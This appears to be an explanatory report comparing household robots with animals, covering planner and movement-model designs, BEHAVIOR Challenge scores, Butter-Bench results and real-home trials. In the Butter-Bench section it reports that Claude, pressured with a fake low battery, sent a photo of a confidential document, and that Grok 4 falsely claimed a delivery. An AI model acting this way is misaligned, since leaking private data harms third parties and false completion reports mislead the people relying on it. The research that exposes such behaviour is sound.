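Software agents mostly work in environments that don't change while the model computes its next step, and they can usually undo a bad edit. A robot carrying a full glass has neither advantage. It has to see where it is going, keep its balance, remember which cupboard it was heading for and react if the glass starts to slip, all at the same time. This makes a robot the closest test of whether AI can match a whole animal. A simulated fly is a weaker test because its world contains only what the experimenters put there.

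Household robots improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. In simulation, the best systems now complete over 40% of chores that take a person several minutes, and sometimes recover from their own mistakes. There is much less evidence that any robot can work through a day in an ordinary home without human help.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many humanoid robots use two AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A planner works out the steps of a task, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. The planner can be large and slow because it makes few decisions, while the movement model has to keep up with the body.

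The start-up Physical Intelligence adds a third model, which draws pictures. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a beetroot in the fridge. Based on the description by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the company's system would work roughly like this:

1. The planner takes the request and the camera images and writes the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. A world model draws what each camera should see when that step is complete. The pictures settle details that the words leave out, such as where the gripper should hold the handle.
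3. The movement model receives the pictures, the written step, current and recent camera images, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a label asking for fast, careful work, because its training included poor attempts that people had labelled as poor.
4. The movement model outputs a "chunk", a short series of movements.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and looks again, and the model produces the next one.
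6. When the door is open, the planner moves on to "pick up the beetroot".

If the beetroot slips out of the gripper, the next images show it on the floor, so the movement model may reach for it again. But if the current step is still "put the beetroot on the shelf", the robot may carry an empty gripper to the fridge. The planner then has to detect the failure and go back a step.

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) show a simulated robot that dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on, although none of its training examples showed a recovery. In another run, the robot put a bin down too early, then dropped a can straight into it, skipping the usual step of picking the bin up. The team's 2025 version made only tentative attempts to recover. They credit the improvement to training on 100 chores instead of 50, which gave the model more situations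 to draw on.

Memory matters even in a task this short, because a closed fridge looks the same before and after the beetroot has gone in. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving their movement model images from the past two seconds and adding a separate network that estimates how much of the task is done.

A robot with legs also has to keep its balance. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Google model controls a humanoid's arms and hands and sends commands to the lower body for how fast to move and which way to face. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, converts these commands into joint movements and keeps the robot upright, a little like the fast circuits in an animal's spinal cord and brainstem.

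### A hundred chores in a simulated house

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest hosted by Stanford University, gives the best numbers on long household tasks. The 2026 contest had 100 chores in seven simulated, house-sized scenes. People first recorded 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, by steering the simulated robot. In the tests, the AI controlled the robot alone, using the robot's cameras and joint positions. It had one and a half times as long as people had taken on average.

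An attempt is a full success only if it meets every goal condition. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit. A robot that put away three of four required plates would score 0.75.

The table includes one system that He and colleagues describe, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It also includes the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics.

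| System | Chores | Full success | Q-score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 | Hidden |
| He and colleagues, second in 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 | Hidden |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 | 45.4% | 0.641 | Public, run by its developers |
| Larchenko and colleagues, ninth in 2026 | 100 | 27.3% | 0.446 | Public, run by its developers |
| GPT-6 Astra with prepared notes | 100 | 37% | Not given | One attempt per chore, run by its developers |

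On the hidden tests, full success more than tripled in a year, even though the robots had less time. The two sets of chores differ, so this is not an exact measure of progress. Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, report that their movement model's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 chores that appeared in both years.

Partial credit can make these robots look more useful than they are, because a partly finished task, such as a third of a cooked meal, may be of little use. Full successes account for 0.412 of He and colleagues' score of 0.615, so the failed attempts met only about a third of their goals on average.

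Larchenko and colleagues also labelled the reasons for failure on ten chores in both years. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, and falls decreased from about 7 to between 4 and 5. Failures from clumsy handling rose from about 30 to 32, perhaps because more attempts reached the difficult handling. For these chores, at least, one weak component, handling, was a bigger problem than poor sequencing, which sceptics who stress integration would not necessarily have predicted.

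### When the planner takes over

Several teams had trouble getting the two models to work together. Larchenko and colleagues first let GPT-6 Astra take over briefly whenever their movement model got stuck, but they could not attribute any improvement to these takeovers. On two chores that involved attaching parts, all eight attempts scored zero, because control went back to a movement model that could not do the precise step.

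*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a closer connection between the planner and the movement model. When something goes wrong, the planner examines what the robot did and what happened, then writes a correction. A small added network uses that correction and the failed movements to change the movement model's next attempt. With this and the other diagnostic tools, full success on the simulated chores rose from 40.6% to 45.4%.

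The same project tested a simpler version on a real robot making filter coffee, which takes about four minutes. After a failure at one of two filter-handling steps, the ordinary movement model completed one step in 14 of 100 trials and the other in 8. Adding a network that took account of recent history raised these figures to 94 and 82. The robot was using its memory of a failure to change its next movement, which is a case of one ability informing another. But the developers had trained the network for these steps, so the result doesn't show that the robot would recover as well from an unexpected problem.

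Larchenko and colleagues did better when they let Astra control the whole attempt. Astra had first practised on other versions of each chore, without any change to its weights. It tried one part at a time, compared its failures with human demonstrations, and wrote recipes for what worked. On the 14 chores they gave it, Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the movement model. They had picked chores where the movement model was weak, so the gap would be smaller across all 100 chores.

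The practice carried over to new layouts in 8 of 17 first attempts. This is lasting learning through notes, like that of the software agents, and it worked for physical skills such as fitting a smoke detector. However, the simulated world stopped while Astra was thinking. A typical attempt took 17 times longer than real time, which is too slow to react to a falling beetroot, and cost tens of dollars.

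### Passing the butter

A robot's clumsy hands can hide how good its planner is, so Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tested planners on a robot without hands. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot built on a robot vacuum base. Ordinary software handled mapping and obstacles, while the model chose actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message.

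The robot's job was to deliver butter. Each model tried the whole job and five parts of it, five times each, without remote control. For comparison, three people steered the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
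| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and people averaged 95%. The models were worst at tasks involving the recipient. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove back to its dock six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning probably overstates its ability, since Sharrock and colleagues think it succeeded by luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through walls, until the robot happened to drift round the corner.

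The scoring was strict in places. In one failed attempt, Claude correctly suspected which bag held the butter, turned to get a better view, became lost and gave up. Every percentage is also rough, because each task had only five attempts. The models were from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra would do.

Sharrock and colleagues also tried something close to a test of competing needs. They made Claude believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger if it sent a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude sent the picture, although it may not have understood that the document was confidential. To find out whether the low battery mattered, the researchers would need to make the same request when the battery was full.

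Neither contest has an animal baseline. The tasks, like LeCun's dishwasher example, are human chores that a cat would mostly fail too, but they are relevant because they require seeing, moving, remembering and planning together for several minutes.

### In real homes, who is in control?

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes it had not been trained in. The company wrote in April 2025 that the model did "not always succeed on the first try". It succeeded at 50% to 80% of tasks in such homes, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with the founders. The company wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before selling to consumers.

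A newer model, π0.7, can combine skills in ways its training didn't cover. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had recorded no demonstrations of this task, and a search of the training data found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some outside data. After a few false starts, the robot did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot did much better on its own.

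Coaching a robot gives it less help than steering it, but a coached robot is still not working alone. The same model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used for folding in its training. It succeeded as often as expert human operators did on their first try with those arms. This is impressive because the operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots, but the result comes from the company that sells the model.

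Independent comparisons on real robots are hard to find. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports tests on 12 tabletop tasks across five household settings, with 20 trials of each. Its movement model succeeded in 57.9% of trials and π0.5 in 26.7%. The model's developers tested both models, and π0.5 was more than a year old by then.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that fetched a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The system's planner can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada gives no success rates and concedes that speed and precision need work. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's own figures show that the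 robots are slow, and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

Companies have also begun to report how long robots work without help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running a Physical Intelligence model was autonomous 92% of the time, which would mean almost five minutes of human help per hour. The share of time a robot works alone can differ greatly from the share of tasks it completes alone. A robot that took three minutes to fold each shirt and needed 15 seconds of help with every one would be autonomous about 92% of the time without completing any shirt by itself.

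The evidence is weakest for humanoids sold to households. The best-known is 1X's NEO. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that NEO is on sale for $20,000 but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praises NEO's touch-sensitive hands but notes that it still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

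Videos are a poor guide to what such robots do by themselves. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in late October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five had no statement either way, and one went unchecked. Without a label, viewers can't tell whether someone was steering the robot.

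### A facsimile of autonomy

Some researchers think that robots of this kind will never be properly autonomous, however much their scores improve. Marshall and Barron (2024) argue in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* that transformers, the type of neural network behind both language models and most vision-language-action models, give "a facsimile of autonomy rather than true autonomy".

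They argue that a transformer selects whichever action its training makes most likely. It fills in between the examples it has seen and becomes unreliable beyond them. An animal also learns from experience, but it chooses with the help of a model of how the world works. They say a transformer has no such model and therefore no reason for what it does, so a robot could not truthfully explain its mistakes. They suspect that people see understanding in these robots because people readily see it in anything that acts a little like a human.

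They contrast this with the honeybee, which does everything in and out of the hive with fewer than 960,000 neurons and, judging by the fruit fly's connectome, probably under half a billion synapses. It flies without practice and can navigate after about twenty minutes of flying around the hive.

Marshall and Barron attribute this efficiency to the structure of the bee's brain. Separate regions process smell, sight and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, each in a way that suits its kind of information. These regions feed into the central complex, which represents where the bee is in relation to the things around it. The bee's needs and past experience affect how much each thing matters, and this determines what the bee does next. A transformer starts without such specialised regions and has to learn everything from data.

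π0.7 includes a world model, and He and colleagues built their entry on a model that predicts future images and actions together. The claim that these robots lack world models is out of date, and the proof in *General agents contain world models* also counts against it.

The warning about unfamiliar situations has held up better. Larchenko and colleagues' older model had scored 0.757 at cooking bacon, but the new one scored zero. In seven of the ten tests, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. A cat that could steal bacon from one shelf could probably also steal it from the shelf below. The new model failed the other three tests too, so the shelf cannot be the whole explanation.

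People who build robots this way reply that variety in the data will solve the problem. BusinessGhana quotes Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that once a model starts to recombine its skills, its abilities grow "more than linearly" with the amount of data. The air fryer and the recovery of the beetroot support the claim that models can recombine skills, because in neither case had the model simply memorised the task. They don't show how fast ability grows with data, and a model that sometimes recombines skills can still fail because a shelf is lower.

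Both sides have a commercial interest in the method they favour, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Marshall helped found Opteran, which develops robot software inspired by insect brains, and owns shares in it. Barron is an unpaid member of its advisory board. Levine's company sells models trained on robot data.

The two approaches may be converging. A robot that has separate models for planning, picturing the goal, moving and balancing is already more like the divided brain that Marshall and Barron recommend than like a single network. The gap in size between robot models and a bee's brain is also smaller than their comparison with giant language models suggests. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, roughly ten times their estimate of the number of synapses in a bee's brain, although a parameter and a synapse are not equivalent.

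### Robot and animal by the numbers

NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and runs for about four hours on an 842 watt-hour battery, according to the maker's figures reported in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). It therefore uses about 210 watts on average. A dog of the same weight needs about 1,400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 70 watts, by a common veterinary formula. The dog's figure includes sleep, which lowers it, and NEO's excludes any computing done elsewhere. The robot probably uses a few times as much energy as the dog, which is not a huge difference for such a new machine.

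Reaction time is a more serious weakness. The humanoid in *CLIFT* plans 1.6 seconds of movement and replans only after carrying it out. A beetroot knocked off a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second, while people react to an unexpected sight in about a quarter of a second. The humanoid's balance controller may respond quickly to a stumble, but it has no information about the beetroot. Other systems check their surroundings more often, or can interrupt a movement when something goes wrong. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents DeepMind's newest planner partly as a way to make robots think fast enough to keep up with physical events.

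The longest well-described tasks that robots do alone take minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks that take more than ten minutes. The maker of the robot NEO says that six minutes of charging gives an hour of use, so batteries do not explain this limit. A mouse, by contrast, looks after itself from a few weeks of age until it dies.

Training is harder to compare. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations amount to about 19.5 hours for each chore, and He and colleagues then used about 7,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train on them. A bee's twenty minutes of flying is far shorter but not directly comparable, because it leaves out evolution, which Marshall and Barron describe as having massively "pre-trained" animal brains. Robots can also do something animals can't, which is to apply what they have learned to a different body. According to Parada, DeepMind's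 on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

None of these contests or trials measured recovery from physical damage such as a broken wrist, though they did test robots that dropped things or fell over. An injured animal can often limp home, rest and heal, while a robot with a broken joint needs a technician and a spare part. A replacement robot, however, can start with everything the old one had learned.
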